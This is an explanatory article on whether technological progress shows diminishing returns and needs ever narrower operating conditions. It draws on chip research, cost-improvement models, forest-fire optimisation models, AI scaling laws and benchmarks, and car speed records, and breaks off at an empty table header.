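# Diminishing returns in technological progress: whether higher performance demands ever more specialised conditions

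## The claim, its separate parts and the terms it uses

Many technologies improve quickly at first and more slowly later. Cars, passenger aircraft and computer chips all had decades of fast progress, after which engineers had to work harder for further gains. One common explanation is that higher performance requires more conditions to be right. Examples in order of increasing speed suggest this pattern: a horse can cross a field, a car needs a road, an airliner needs a runway, and the fastest cars ever built need a flat, dry desert.

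If the rule were general, it would matter well beyond transport, for example in artificial intelligence (AI). Passenger aircraft speed climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of AI capabilities and risks, uses this history as an analogy for a future in which AI progress stalls.

Machines cannot all be ranked on a single scale of "narrower conditions". An airliner needs a runway at each end of the trip, but it can cross oceans and mountain ranges that stop any car. A condition that is special in one decade may also be commonplace a few decades later. Good roads were scarce when the first cars appeared and are ordinary now because governments built them.

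The performance frontier is the best value of a chosen measure that anyone has achieved by a given date, such as the highest speed or the highest chip density. A plateau is a period of years in which the frontier does not move. Operating conditions are everything that must hold for a technology to reach its stated performance, including surface, temperature, load, inputs, upkeep and rules.

It also matters whether the claim refers to conditions of production, which the maker needs to build the technology, or conditions of use, which the user must supply for it to perform. One can become more specialised while the other becomes less so. A chip maker needs a purpose-built factory, for example, but a phone's owner can carry the chip in a pocket.

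### Three claims that people run together

The argument about horses and deserts contains three separate claims:

- A (rising cost): each further gain at the frontier costs more than the one before.
- B (narrowing): each further gain at the frontier is available under a smaller range of operating conditions.
- C (widening gap): the best performance pulls further and further away from what ordinary users get.

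Rising cost is, in principle, the easiest part of the claim to test. A record of what people spent on each equal step of improvement supports the claim if spending per step rises and counts against it otherwise. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as spending and what counts as an equal step.

A series of frontier results would support narrowing if the later ones failed under conditions that the earlier ones tolerated. Later results that held under the same or wider conditions would count against it. Engineers sometimes record results together with the conditions they hold under. *Technology Dynamics* (Murray, 2008), a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, charts the data rates of tools that send measurements up from the bottom of an oil well, and distinguishes rates available only in shallow wells from rates available under all well conditions.

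People who attempt a speed record choose the best surface and weather they can find, because only the highest figure counts. The use of a desert for record runs therefore does not by itself establish that higher speeds require narrower conditions. It is more telling to compare speeds under the same conditions over time. If the speed that cars can reach on an ordinary wet road rises decade by decade alongside the record, then the conditions for any given speed are getting wider, even though record attempts still take place in the desert.

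A claim that a gap is widening is about a ratio, so testing it requires data on both the frontier and the typical case for the same years. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, analysed about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each attribute, such as memory clock speed, they found the threshold for the best 1 percent of each year's products and defined the frontier as the best threshold to date. Across the 29 attributes they studied in detail, the median share of product records that reached at least three quarters of the frontier was 1.46 percent.

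That gap is wide, but the share pools all the years together, so it can't show whether the gap is widening. M'Hamdi and Jeong also define a lead ratio, which is the performance of a near-best product divided by that of the median product, and compare it at the start and end of each series. A rising ratio would support claim C, and a flat or falling one would count against it.

Even a rising ratio need not come from engineering, because buyers may have no use for the best component and the law may forbid the highest speed. *This is NOT the worst LLM you'll ever use*, an essay on large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), gives the example of a car that can reach 130 mph but whose owner drives it at 65 to 90 for legal and safety reasons.

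Any of the three claims can hold without the others. A driver who takes the same car from a wet road to a salt flat goes faster under narrower conditions with almost no extra engineering. Rising costs can even narrow the gap between the frontier and ordinary products, because ordinary products have time to catch up if the frontier becomes too expensive to advance.

### Diminishing returns to what?

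Diminishing returns means that each further unit of an input produces a smaller gain than the unit before. Economists worked out the idea for farmland in the early nineteenth century, and a farm is still the simplest example. Suppose seed costs a dollar a kilogram. If the first kilogram yields a ton of grain, the second half a ton and the third a quarter of a ton, then the three batches of grain cost one, two and four dollars a ton. The field stays the same size throughout, because in the textbook definition one input grows while the others stay fixed.

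Hardly anything stays fixed while a technology develops, so "diminishing returns" has no definite meaning until someone names the input. Whether the same machine shows diminishing returns can depend on whether the input is money, researchers, calendar time or computing power.

Whether progress in computer chips has slowed depends on whether it is measured against time or research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) examined Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They found little or no slowdown over time, with growth of around 35 percent a year for nearly half a century. But research effort, which they measured by dividing semiconductor firms' research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, had risen 18-fold since 1971 while the growth rate stayed the same. The size of the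 decline in growth per unit of effort depends heavily on whose research is counted. It is 8-fold on their most conservative measure and nearly 350-fold for Intel alone, but every measure shows a decline.

The economist Brad DeLong (2017) objected to this measure in *Must-Read*, replying to an earlier draft that put the rise in researchers at 25-fold. He pointed out that chips had by then become some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did, with 25 times the researchers. Counted that way, each researcher was adding more than a million times as much density as a researcher in 1970, and returns were not diminishing.

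Both calculations are correct and differ only in what they count as an equal step. Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth, and they acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentage growth is the better measure if users value each doubling about equally, while DeLong's is better if they value each added transistor equally. Claim A can be checked only if it specifies which measure it uses.

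Murray reproduces a 1992 study by the management scholar Clayton Christensen, who found that the density of data on disks rose by a steady 34 percent a year between 1970 and 1989, almost the same pace as chips. He also found that the improvement per unit of engineering effort was increasing. This appears to be the opposite of the chip result, though part of the difference may again come from whether improvement is measured as added density or as percentage growth.

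### How a choice of measure creates or hides a plateau

The choice of performance measure matters as much as the choice of input. *Scaling laws and likely limits to AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that transistor density in chips followed its old trend until the 2010s and then fell behind, while cost per transistor and energy use per computation kept improving. The technology therefore appears to be levelling off when measured by density but still on course when measured by cost, which is arguably closer to what buyers wanted.

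The answer can also depend on how terms are defined. According to the research group AI Impacts (2019), no car driven through its wheels has held the land speed record since 1964, when jet-propelled vehicles were taking over. Whether the record then stalled or rose sharply depends on whether jet-propelled vehicles count as cars.

Short plateaus are also weak evidence that progress has permanently stalled, because a frontier that advances in jumps will appear stuck much of the time. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's component data, 77.8 percent of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. On average, the opening jump accounted for 79 percent of the improvement over the three years that began with it.

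### S-curves, power laws and logarithmic scales

The standard picture of a maturing technology is the S-curve, in which performance rises slowly with effort, then steeply, then slowly again. Murray explains this shape by what engineers do at each stage. Early on, they run experiments that mostly fail. Once they settle on a common design, they can work on narrow, well-defined problems, and progress speeds up. Finally, they approach a physical limit set by their basic design choice.

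Murray's example is phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical used in plastics and paint. Between 1940 and 1958, scientists put about 100 person-years into making it more efficiently from naphthalene, and yields improved steadily. Another 70 person-years up to 1972 brought little further improvement. By then a different raw material, orthoxylene, offered more product per pound and had its own curve of improvement.

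A technology's history may therefore consist of several successive S-curves. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on forecasting AI (a sigmoid is an S-curve), describes the airspeed record as a series of such curves from three or four generations of engine. Its main point is that every S-curve must eventually flatten, but knowing this doesn't tell us when. Murray similarly calls the S-curve "not a magic forecasting tool".

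A power law describes a different kind of slowdown, with no final plateau. Multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. For example, a hypothetical AI system might have an error rate of 50 percent with one unit of compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run it), and every tenfold increase in compute might multiply that error rate by 0.8.

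| Compute (units) | Error rate | Fall in error from the last tenfold increase | Fall per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | – |
| 10 | 40% | 10 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 32% | 8 points | 0.09 points |
| 1,000 | 25.6% | 6.4 points | 0.007 points |

The formula is error = 50 × C^(−0.097), where C is compute. Each halving of the error takes about 1,300 times as much compute. Returns to compute diminish severely from the start, but more compute always reduces the error.

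Charts of such relations usually have logarithmic scales, on which equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth over time appears as a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, and a power law does when both axes are. When the horizontal axis shows input on a logarithmic scale, each of these evenly spaced marks represents ten times as much input as the one before, so a straight line is easy to misread as steady progress from equal additions of input.

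Progress can still be steady over time if the input grows fast enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has recently grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, the invented system's error would be about 14 percent lower each year than the year before, even with diminishing returns to compute throughout. How long that could last depends on who pays for the compute and how fast its price falls.

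### How an AI model is trained, run and tested

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. In pre-training, the first stage, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, such as pieces of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good outputs, including automatic rewards in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Running the finished model is called inference. "Reasoning" models use extra compute during inference to work through intermediate steps before they answer, so developers can improve performance by adding compute during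 either training or inference.

A scaling law is a fitted formula, often a power law, that relates a model's error to its size, data or compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that these formulas summarise past observations and may break down beyond them, and that they predict technical error rather than value to a user.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks have a top score, so results can plateau even if the models keep improving. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks to see whether the five best models' scores were so close that measurement error could explain the differences. By its index, 29 had high or very high saturation, the paper's term for this loss of power to tell models apart. Scores can also bunch together at a low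 level, so the count includes both tasks that models have mastered and tests too coarse to separate them. Larger test sets did show less bunching. On one programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, some tests rejected working programs.

The kind of task also matters. An easily checked task is one whose result someone can mark right or wrong with little effort, such as a formal proof or a program with tests. An open-ended task has no such test, and the quality of the work is a matter of judgement or of later results. An easy check is an operating condition for AI, much as a smooth surface is for a car. If further gains in AI appeared only on easily checked tasks, that would be narrowing in the sense of claim B.

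### What evidence can test each claim

Records of inputs, such as research budgets, head counts and the compute used for successive AI models, provide evidence about rising cost but not about narrowing, because they do not show the conditions in which the resulting machine will work.

Testing for narrowing requires evidence that lists the conditions. Speed records are useful because organisers and teams document the surface, the weather and the vehicle, although the choice of ideal sites biases the records towards the claim. Engineering cases allow a finer test because one can list the conditions for manufacture separately from those for use. For AI, the corresponding test compares progress on easily checked tasks with progress on open-ended ones.

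Testing whether the gap is widening requires paired measurements. In transport, these are record speeds and the speeds of scheduled services. In AI, they are benchmark scores and results in actual work, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that systems often do worse than in controlled tests. A shortfall in one year cannot settle claim C, which is about whether the shortfall grows.

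Studies that cover many technologies provide evidence of how general these patterns are, which no single case can establish. Theoretical models can derive rising cost or narrowing from stated assumptions, but measurement is needed to determine whether those assumptions hold for a given technology. The record of past forecasts shows whether people who reasoned from cars and aircraft to another technology were right.

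## Theoretical models of slowing progress and of fragile high performance

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright showed that the cost of building an aeroplane of a given design fell along a power law as the factory built more of them. Researchers have since fitted similar curves to many other products. Typically, cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, so the 200th item costs 80 percent as much as the 100th. That saving takes a hundred extra items, whereas the first 20 percent saving takes only one.

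This is claim A, rising cost, with production as the input. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) attributes the curve to dependencies between the parts of a design.

### Random trials on connected parts

Their model describes a design with n parts, which can be physical components or steps in a process. Each part has a cost, and the cost of the whole is the sum. A change to one part affects the costs of d parts: the part itself and d − 1 others. Designers improve the whole by repeating four steps:

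1. Pick a part at random.
2. Identify the d parts that a change to it would affect.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of those parts.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than the old sum, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

The simplest case is a part that affects nothing else (d = 1), with new costs equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, a new draw is lower with probability c. A lower draw lands on average halfway between zero and c, so it saves c/2. Multiplying the two gives the expected change per trial:

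dc/dt = −c²/2, where t is the number of trials.

The cost falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of trials, so each halving of the cost requires doubling the total number of trials. A success halves the cost on average, however low it already is, but successes become rarer as the cost falls. On average, one trial in two succeeds at a cost of 0.5, and one in a hundred at a cost of 0.01.

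The wait for an improvement grows faster when parts are connected. With two parts, a trial is like picking a random point in a square, with the two new costs as its coordinates. The trial succeeds only if the costs add up to less than the current sum C, which puts the point in a corner triangle of area C²/2. With three parts, the square becomes a cube and the corner region has volume C³/6. With d parts, the chance of success is proportional to C to the power d.

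Halving the cost therefore divides the chance of success by 2 to the power d. Since each success still removes a roughly constant share of the cost, the total number of trials must rise by the same factor for each halving:

cost ∝ trials^(−1/d)

| Parts affected by each change (d) | Fall in cost when trials double | Increase in trials that halves the cost | Increase in trials that cuts the cost to one eighth |
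|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 8-fold | 512-fold |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024-fold | about 1.07 billion-fold |

The row for d = 3 is close to the typical 20 percent that researchers find in factories. The exponent in the full formula is −1/(γd), where γ measures how rare good versions of a single part are, and the table sets γ to 1. The number of parts, n, has no effect on the long-run rate, although a design with more parts takes longer to settle into the power law. A machine with a thousand nearly independent parts will eventually improve faster than one with ten parts that all affect one another.

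In real designs some parts have more connections than others, and the part that is hardest to improve determines how fast the whole design improves in the long run. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-part design in which one part could improve only through changes that affected four parts at once, while every other part could improve through changes that affected fewer. The difficult part came to account for most of the cost. Total cost stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply whenever a trial improved that part. A plateau can therefore end even if the rules of the search stay the same.

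The trials in this model are blind, because each one draws new costs independently of earlier results. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who draws on science and past designs should do better, and the history of chips suggests the advantage is large. Even with d = 1, the gain in density that DeLong counted would take about 32 million times as many trials in the model, but it took only 25 times as many researchers. Either each researcher came to run vastly more trials, or the trials were far from blind. It also isn't obvious what should count as a trial. Most studies use cumulative production as a stand-in, and others use research spending or time.

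The model also keeps the connections between parts fixed, whereas engineers can redesign a product so that its parts affect one another less. Reducing d from 10 to 3 would mean that each halving of cost takes 8 times as many trials, rather than 1,024 times as many. The model also lets costs fall towards zero with no physical limit. In practice, physics can make gains harder to achieve even when no search is involved, as air drag does for fast cars. AI scaling laws are power laws too, but many different processes produce power laws, so the shared shape is weak evidence of a shared cause.

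### A growing supply of ideas

Blind search slows down partly because the pool of possible solutions never changes. In Basnet and Magee's (2016) *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, the pool grows because inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, which can then be combined further. One simulation starts with ten basic ideas. At each step the ideas pair up, and a quarter of the pairs produce a new idea, so the pool grows by about 12 percent a step for as long as the simulation runs.

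Engineers in each field then try to build these ideas into products, but connections between parts slow them down. Progress is exponential over time in every field, at a rate proportional to 1/d, so it is slower where parts affect one another more.

This is compatible with the earlier model. If the number of trials doubles every year, the cost in McNerney and colleagues' model halves every year with d = 1, every three years with d = 3 and every ten years with d = 10. Progress over time never slows even though returns to trials diminish severely, much as Bloom and colleagues found for chips.

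Whether the supply of ideas can keep growing is a separate question. Basnet and Magee assume that science and engineering each run into barriers that the other can remove. The skill of grinding lenses for spectacles, for example, led to better telescopes, which gave astronomers new things to explain. The model in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* gives a less hopeful result. Accumulated knowledge makes further innovation easier, and growth is exponential at first. But people must learn what is already known before they can add to it, and learning always takes time and effort, so growth follows an S-curve and eventually stops at a ceiling. The ceiling remains even if learning gets easier as knowledge accumulates, as it might with printing and formal education.

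Some evidence suggests that technologies improve more slowly when their parts interfere with one another. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, compared 27 fields of technology whose performance had improved by 3 to 65 percent a year. Charts of how parts depend on one another were available for hardly any of these fields, so they used patents instead. They read 60 patents to find words, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", that tend to appear when one part of a design causes trouble for another. They narrowed the list to six words and counted them in each field's patents. Fields with fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the count was 0.56 (p = 0.002), which accounts for about 31 percent of the variation between fields. The true relationship could be stronger, because a word count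 is a crude measure of how parts interact, but other causes could still explain much of the variation.

### Exhausted instruments and exhausted designs

In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher (1996) attributes the rising cost of scientific discovery to instruments. He describes science as a kind of exploration through ranges of temperature, pressure, field strength and particle energy. Human senses work well near everyday conditions, so scientists started there and found what they could with little equipment. To find more, they had to build instruments that produced or detected conditions further from everyday life.

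Rescher borrows a comparison from the physicist Arthur Eddington. A fisherman whose net has a two-inch mesh will never catch smaller fish, however long he stays at sea. Scientific equipment comes in generations, each roughly ten times as powerful or precise as the one before. Once scientists have made the major discoveries that one generation allows, more work with the same instruments similarly yields little. Further major discoveries require the next generation, which is more complex and expensive.

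Physical limits make diminishing returns worse. Nothing can be colder than absolute zero, and Rescher argues that each 10 percent step toward such a limit is much harder than the last. Suppose a laboratory removes 10 percent of the remaining temperature at each step. It needs 44 steps to get from room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero, to 3 degrees above it, and another 44 to reach 0.03. If each step costs 10 percent more than the one before, the second 44 steps cost about 66 times as much as the first 44.

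Rescher thinks nature has new phenomena at every range of conditions, so he expects discovery to continue, but at ever greater expense. He supports this with analogies and examples rather than a record of what successive discoveries cost. His argument also depends on scientists learning all they can from each generation of instruments, but a new theory or a better method of analysis could reveal more in old data.

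One of his examples also weakens the case for narrowing. The emanation electroscope, which measures how quickly a gas loses its radioactivity, was a research instrument in the early twentieth century, but graduate students were using it by the mid-1930s and college students by 1949. A cheap model later began to reach high schools. Researchers had meanwhile moved on to better equipment. Any given measurement could be made in increasingly ordinary conditions, even though work at the frontier required increasingly extreme ones. People may also be able to use knowledge without the extreme equipment needed to produce it.

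Devendra Sahal, who studied how technologies develop, argued that engineers eventually approach the best version of a basic design, and further progress then has to wait for a new one, as in Murray's account of the S-curve. He called a basic design of this kind a technological guidepost, which TheoryHub's page on the term defines as a basic design that charts the course of later innovation. He used the term again in *Technological guideposts and innovation avenues* (1985).

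In *Who Learns What?*, Cantley and Sahal (1979) describe how engineers get past such limits. Simply making a machine bigger eventually fails because its properties grow at different rates. For example, doubling every length multiplies surface area by four and volume by eight. Engineers then have to change the machine's form, which usually makes it more complex.

High-voltage power lines have gone through this process repeatedly. Below 345 kilovolts, lightning was the main concern in designing insulation. The main concern became switching surges at 500 kilovolts, audible noise at 765, and at 1,100 electrostatic induction, in which the line's field builds up charge on nearby objects. Engineers had to meet a new condition with each increase, but meeting it could be cheap. At 500 kilovolts, adding a fairly inexpensive resistor and switch to the circuit breakers was enough to keep the higher voltage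 economical.

Power stations fared worse. The largest generating units that British utilities ordered grew from 60 megawatts in 1950 to 660 in 1966. Rotors over about 160 tons were too heavy to transport, so builders had to do more assembly on site, where good work is harder. Cantley and Sahal report American records from the 1960s and 1970s in which units of 60 to 89 megawatts were available 91.7 percent of the time and units of 600 megawatts or more only about 73 percent. Unplanned outages rose from 2 to about 16 percent.

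Cantley and Sahal attribute the loss of reliability to complexity and to materials working closer to their limits. But the largest units were also the newest, so inexperience may explain part of it. The larger units could still supply far more power. A 600-megawatt unit that is available 73 percent of the time can supply an average of 438 megawatts, over six times as much as a 75-megawatt unit available 91.7 percent of the time. However, its owner needs more backup for the days when it fails.

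Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, suggest why engineers may keep a basic design even when a new one would restart progress. Some parts of a product affect many of its functions at once. Changing such a part may improve one function but is likely to damage several others, so engineers leave it as it is and improve the parts around it. This is the same obstacle as a high d in McNerney and colleagues' model. It implies that a basic design can persist long after better ones have become possible.

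### Highly optimized tolerance

These models all concern the effort needed to improve a technology. None of them implies claim B, that a better machine works under a smaller range of conditions. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* provides a mechanism for claim B. The term refers to systems optimised by design or natural selection to withstand expected hazards, but fragile to unexpected ones.

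Their main example is a forest on a square grid of 32 by 32 sites. Each site either holds a tree or is empty. A single spark then lands somewhere. If it hits an empty site, nothing happens. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through a chain of neighbours. The yield is the average share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards:

yield = share planted − average share burnt

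The planner knows how likely a spark is at each site and chooses which sites to leave empty to maximise the yield.

If the planner plants trees at random, extra trees raise the yield only up to a point. On a large grid, once trees fill about 59 percent of the sites, they begin to form a single cluster that spans the forest, and one spark can burn most of it. A planner who chooses the sites can reach much higher yields by leaving lines of empty sites as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle started with an empty grid, added one tree at a time wherever it would give the highest expected yield, and reached yields above 0.9.

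To achieve this, the planner puts most of the firebreaks where sparks are common, because firebreaks take up land that could hold trees. This leaves many small patches of trees in those areas and a few large ones where sparks are rare.

Matching the layout to where sparks usually fall also makes the forest fragile. If sparks start to fall evenly across the forest, they hit each patch in proportion to its size, and large fires become more common than small ones. If a tree grows in a firebreak, fire can spread through it into the next patch. In a randomly planted forest, changing where sparks fall or slightly changing the layout does not alter the pattern of fires.

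Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the model and found that the best patch area is proportional to the probability of a spark raised to the power −2/3. Suppose, for example, that a forest has two equal halves, and sparks are eight times as likely in the north as in the south. The best southern patches are then four times as large as the northern ones. The table compares the average area burnt under this layout with that under two less specialised ones that use the same total length of firebreak. The unit of area is the smallest patch in the first layout.

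| Layout | Sparks as expected | Sparks spread evenly | North and south reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern patches 4 times as large | 1.33 | 2.50 | 3.67 |
| Southern patches twice as large | 1.44 | 1.94 | 2.45 |
| All patches the same size | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 |

The most specialised layout is the best of the three if the planner is right about the sparks and the worst if the planner is wrong. It is better than the last layout only if the chance of a reversal is below about 19 percent.

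Carlson and Doyle stress that the model does not realistically represent any particular system, including forests. But they find the same combination of high performance and sensitivity in other systems, such as water flowing through pipes. In straight, smooth pipes, water can flow without turbulence up to a Reynolds number (which rises with flow speed and pipe width) of about 100,000, while in rough, twisting pipes turbulence starts below 1,000. At the same pressure, the smooth pipe carries far more water, but this advantage is sensitive to slight wall roughness and vibration, which hardly matter in an ordinary pipe.

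*Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* applies the idea to the ageing immune system. In its model, the body gradually replaces unspecialised cells with memory cells tuned to past infections. This improves defences against common infections but weakens defences against rare ones, even if no cell is defective, because the body has a limited number of cells to divide between them.

### What it costs to avoid ruin

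Newman and colleagues object that maximising the average yield is a poor goal even when the sparks fall as expected. The optimised forest still has very large patches in its safe areas. Sparks rarely land there, but when they do, the losses are enormous. Such disasters are more common than a bell-shaped distribution would predict. Newman and colleagues compare the planner to a gambler who maximises average winnings and is certain to go broke eventually.

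They therefore gave the planner an aversion to large losses. If s is the share of the forest that burns, the planner maximises the average of (1 − s)^α/α instead of the average yield. The two goals are the same when α = 1. Lower values of α give more weight to large fires, and when α is negative, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad. Losing half the forest is about 19 times as bad as losing a tenth of it when α = −3, compared with five times when α = 1.

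The cautious planner makes the largest patches smaller, so very large fires become much rarer. Newman and colleagues compared average yields on a grid of 128 by 128 sites. The yield was 0.904 for the planner who cared only about the average, 0.900 for a cautious planner with α = −3, and 0.888 for a more cautious one with α = −5, which is a loss of less than 2 percent.

If that result were general, high performance would need only slightly wider margins to be safe, and claim B would be much weaker. But the yields are for sparks that fall as expected. Newman and colleagues only conjecture that the cautious design also copes better with moved sparks and broken firebreaks, reasoning that smaller patches limit the damage. They also note that the cautious design could sacrifice more performance in other versions of the model, such as one where firebreaks are expensive.

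The two-part forest above supports the conjecture. Making the southern patches twice as large as the northern ones, instead of four times as large, increases the expected burn by 8 percent but reduces the burn after a reversal by a third. The increase is small because performance changes little close to an optimum. Carlson and Doyle had pointed out that engineers often back off from the peak for this reason. A design that sets a record may thus be much more fragile than one that performs almost as well.

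### When the budget is fixed and when it grows

In both versions of the forest, firebreaks are limited. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, describe two ways to represent this limit. The planner either has a fixed total amount of firebreak or pays a price for each unit. They found that the choice between them has little effect on the distribution of fire sizes. But it matters for claim B, because only a planner who pays per unit will build more firebreaks when they get cheaper.

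A simpler example illustrates claim B using only a fixed budget. Suppose a machine performs at its peak within a certain range of temperatures and does not work outside it, and that peak performance multiplied by the width of the range always equals 400. A machine with a peak of 10 then works over a range of 40 degrees. Doubling the peak to 20 halves the range to 20 degrees, and each further doubling halves it again.

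Some real devices behave like this. For a common type of electronic amplifier, amplification multiplied by the range of frequencies it handles is roughly constant. If this product is one million, the amplifier can amplify a signal 10 times up to 100,000 cycles a second, or 100 times up to 10,000. But a better amplifier has a larger product, so it can amplify more over the same range or a wider one.

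The same is true of the machine. If its budget grows while its peak doubles, the range may shrink, stay the same or widen:

| Peak performance | Range with a fixed budget | Range if the budget grows 50% per step | Range if the budget doubles per step | Range if the budget triples per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40° | 40° | 40° | 40° |
| 20 | 20° | 30° | 40° | 60° |
| 40 | 10° | 22.5° | 40° | 90° |
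| 80 | 5° | 16.9° | 40° | 135° |

At each step, the range is multiplied by the budget's growth factor divided by the peak's growth factor, so it narrows only if the budget grows more slowly than the peak. A trade-off between height and width at any one time therefore does not imply that the range narrows over time. The same holds in the forest model. Doubling the length of firebreak shrinks every patch to a quarter of its area. The most specialised layout then loses 0.92 units even when north and south are reversed, which is less than the 1.33 units it lost before under the conditions it was designed for.

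Here the budget is anything that lets a designer have more of both height and width, including money, better materials and better knowledge. Knowledge can even remove the need for the trade-off. Carlson and Doyle note that a planner who knew exactly where the next spark would land could leave that one site empty and lose no trees, which on their grid means 1,023 trees on 1,024 sites. Similarly, a machine that measures the temperature and adjusts itself can keep a high, narrow peak wherever it is needed, if the sensors and controls don't use up too much of the budget.

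Even with a fixed budget, a narrow machine may be a sensible choice. If temperatures are equally likely to fall anywhere within a span of 40 degrees, the machine with a peak of 10 always works and the one with a peak of 80 works an eighth of the time, so both average 10. But an owner who can keep the temperature within the second machine's range always gets 80 from it. People may therefore adopt more specialised machines because they have become better at controlling conditions, as with cars and good roads.

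The benefit of specialising also depends on how long the conditions last. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* models organisms whose surroundings alternate regularly between two states. In the long run, mutations that specialise a lineage for the current state benefit it only until that state is half over. After that, mutations suited to the next state benefit it more. A firm faces a similar choice when it builds a specialised factory, which, as Cantley and Sahal point out, is harder to use for anything else.

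Several specialised designs can together cover a wide range of conditions. With a fixed budget of 400 per machine, eight machines that each have a peak of 80 can cover the same 40 degrees as one machine with a peak of 10, though they cost eight times as much. Murmann and Frenken summarise a 1999 study by Frenken, Saviotti and Trommetter, which found that aircraft had a single dominant design only from 1933 to 1942, and that outside those years the variety of designs increased as aircraft came to offer a wider range of services.

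## Speed records and the conditions they needed

Speed records can help test both rising cost (claim A) and narrowing (claim B). For anything that moves through air, part of the cost follows from physics.

### Why power grows with the cube of speed

A moving car pushes air out of its way. In one second, a car with frontal area A and speed v runs into a column of air v metres long, with a volume of A × v. If the air has density ρ, its mass is ρ × A × v. The car sets this air moving at a speed roughly proportional to its own, and the energy of each kilogram of moving air grows with the square of its speed. Multiplying the mass by the energy per kilogram gives the power the car needs:

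power = ½ × C × ρ × A × v³

C is the drag coefficient, a measured number that depends on the car's shape. Dividing the power by the speed gives the drag force, which grows with v².

Doubling a car's power therefore raises its speed by only 26 percent. Suppose a car needs 100 horsepower (hp) to overcome drag at 100 mph. It needs another 33 hp to reach 110 mph, but going from 300 to 310 mph takes another 279 hp. At any speed, though, going 1 percent faster takes about 3 percent more power. The formula holds only while C stays the same, and C rises sharply near the speed of sound.

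*This is NOT the worst LLM you'll ever use* compares two fast production cars, the 240 mph McLaren F1 of the 1990s and the 308 mph electric Yangwang U9 Xtreme, and describes the gain as minuscule for the engineering it took. Overcoming drag at the higher speed takes (308/240)³ = 2.1 times the power. The McLaren had about 620 hp, so a car of the same size and shape would need about 1,310 hp to reach 308 mph. The Yangwang has at least 2,959 hp (Chilton, 2026, *313 MPH Yangwang U9 Xtreme Is First Production Car To Break 500*), which is 4.8 times as much as the McLaren.

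Several things could account for the other 1,650 hp. Сечнев (2026) reports in *Электрический гиперкар Yangwang U9 Xtreme побил рекорд скорости* that the Yangwang has 1,217 metric horsepower per tonne. This implies a weight of about 2.5 tonnes, more than twice the McLaren's. A heavy car with barely enough power for 308 mph would gain the last few miles per hour slowly and need a very long road, so spare power shortens the run-up. The car also set a lap record for electric production cars at the Nürburgring, a twisting German circuit where acceleration matters more than top speed. Its large wing presses the tyres onto the road but adds drag. The quoted power is a maximum that the battery may not sustain at full speed.

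The Yangwang U9 Xtreme's latest record suggests that the rated power of its motors had not limited its speed. On 31 October 2026 the car reached 490 km/h on a highway in Abu Dhabi. *BYDs Yangwang U9 Xtreme erreicht 503 km/h auf der Wüstenautobahn* (Kunde, 2026) reports that engineers spent that night changing how they warmed the battery and motors before each run, tilting the rear wing more steeply, and adjusting the suspension and tyre pressures. The next day the car reached 503.17 km/h (312.66 mph) with the same motors. Overcoming drag at that speed takes about 8 percent more power than at 490 km/h, before counting the extra drag from the steeper wing.

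Comparing the horsepower of older and newer cars can also make speed seem to require less power over time. The essay gives the 1927 Duesenberg Model J 265 hp and a top speed of 119 mph. By the cube rule, a car of the same shape would need about 2,170 hp to reach 240 mph, but the McLaren reached that speed with 620 hp because it was lower and smoother.

Cars built to set speed records show the same improvement. In 1964 Donald Campbell's Bluebird CN7 averaged 403 mph on Lake Eyre, a dry salt lake in Australia, with a 4,000 hp gas turbine. Kovac reports in *Land speed record holder shatters hydrogen car record with 406-mph race* that the JCB Hydromax averaged 406 mph in August 2026 with two 800 hp hydrogen-burning engines. Campbell's track was damp and soft, so his car could probably have gone faster on good salt. Even so, the power needed to reach about 400 mph seems to have fallen by more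 than half. Better designs reduce the power needed to reach a given speed, although going faster with the same design always takes more power.

### Eight records and what they took

| Record | Speed | Date and place | Special arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
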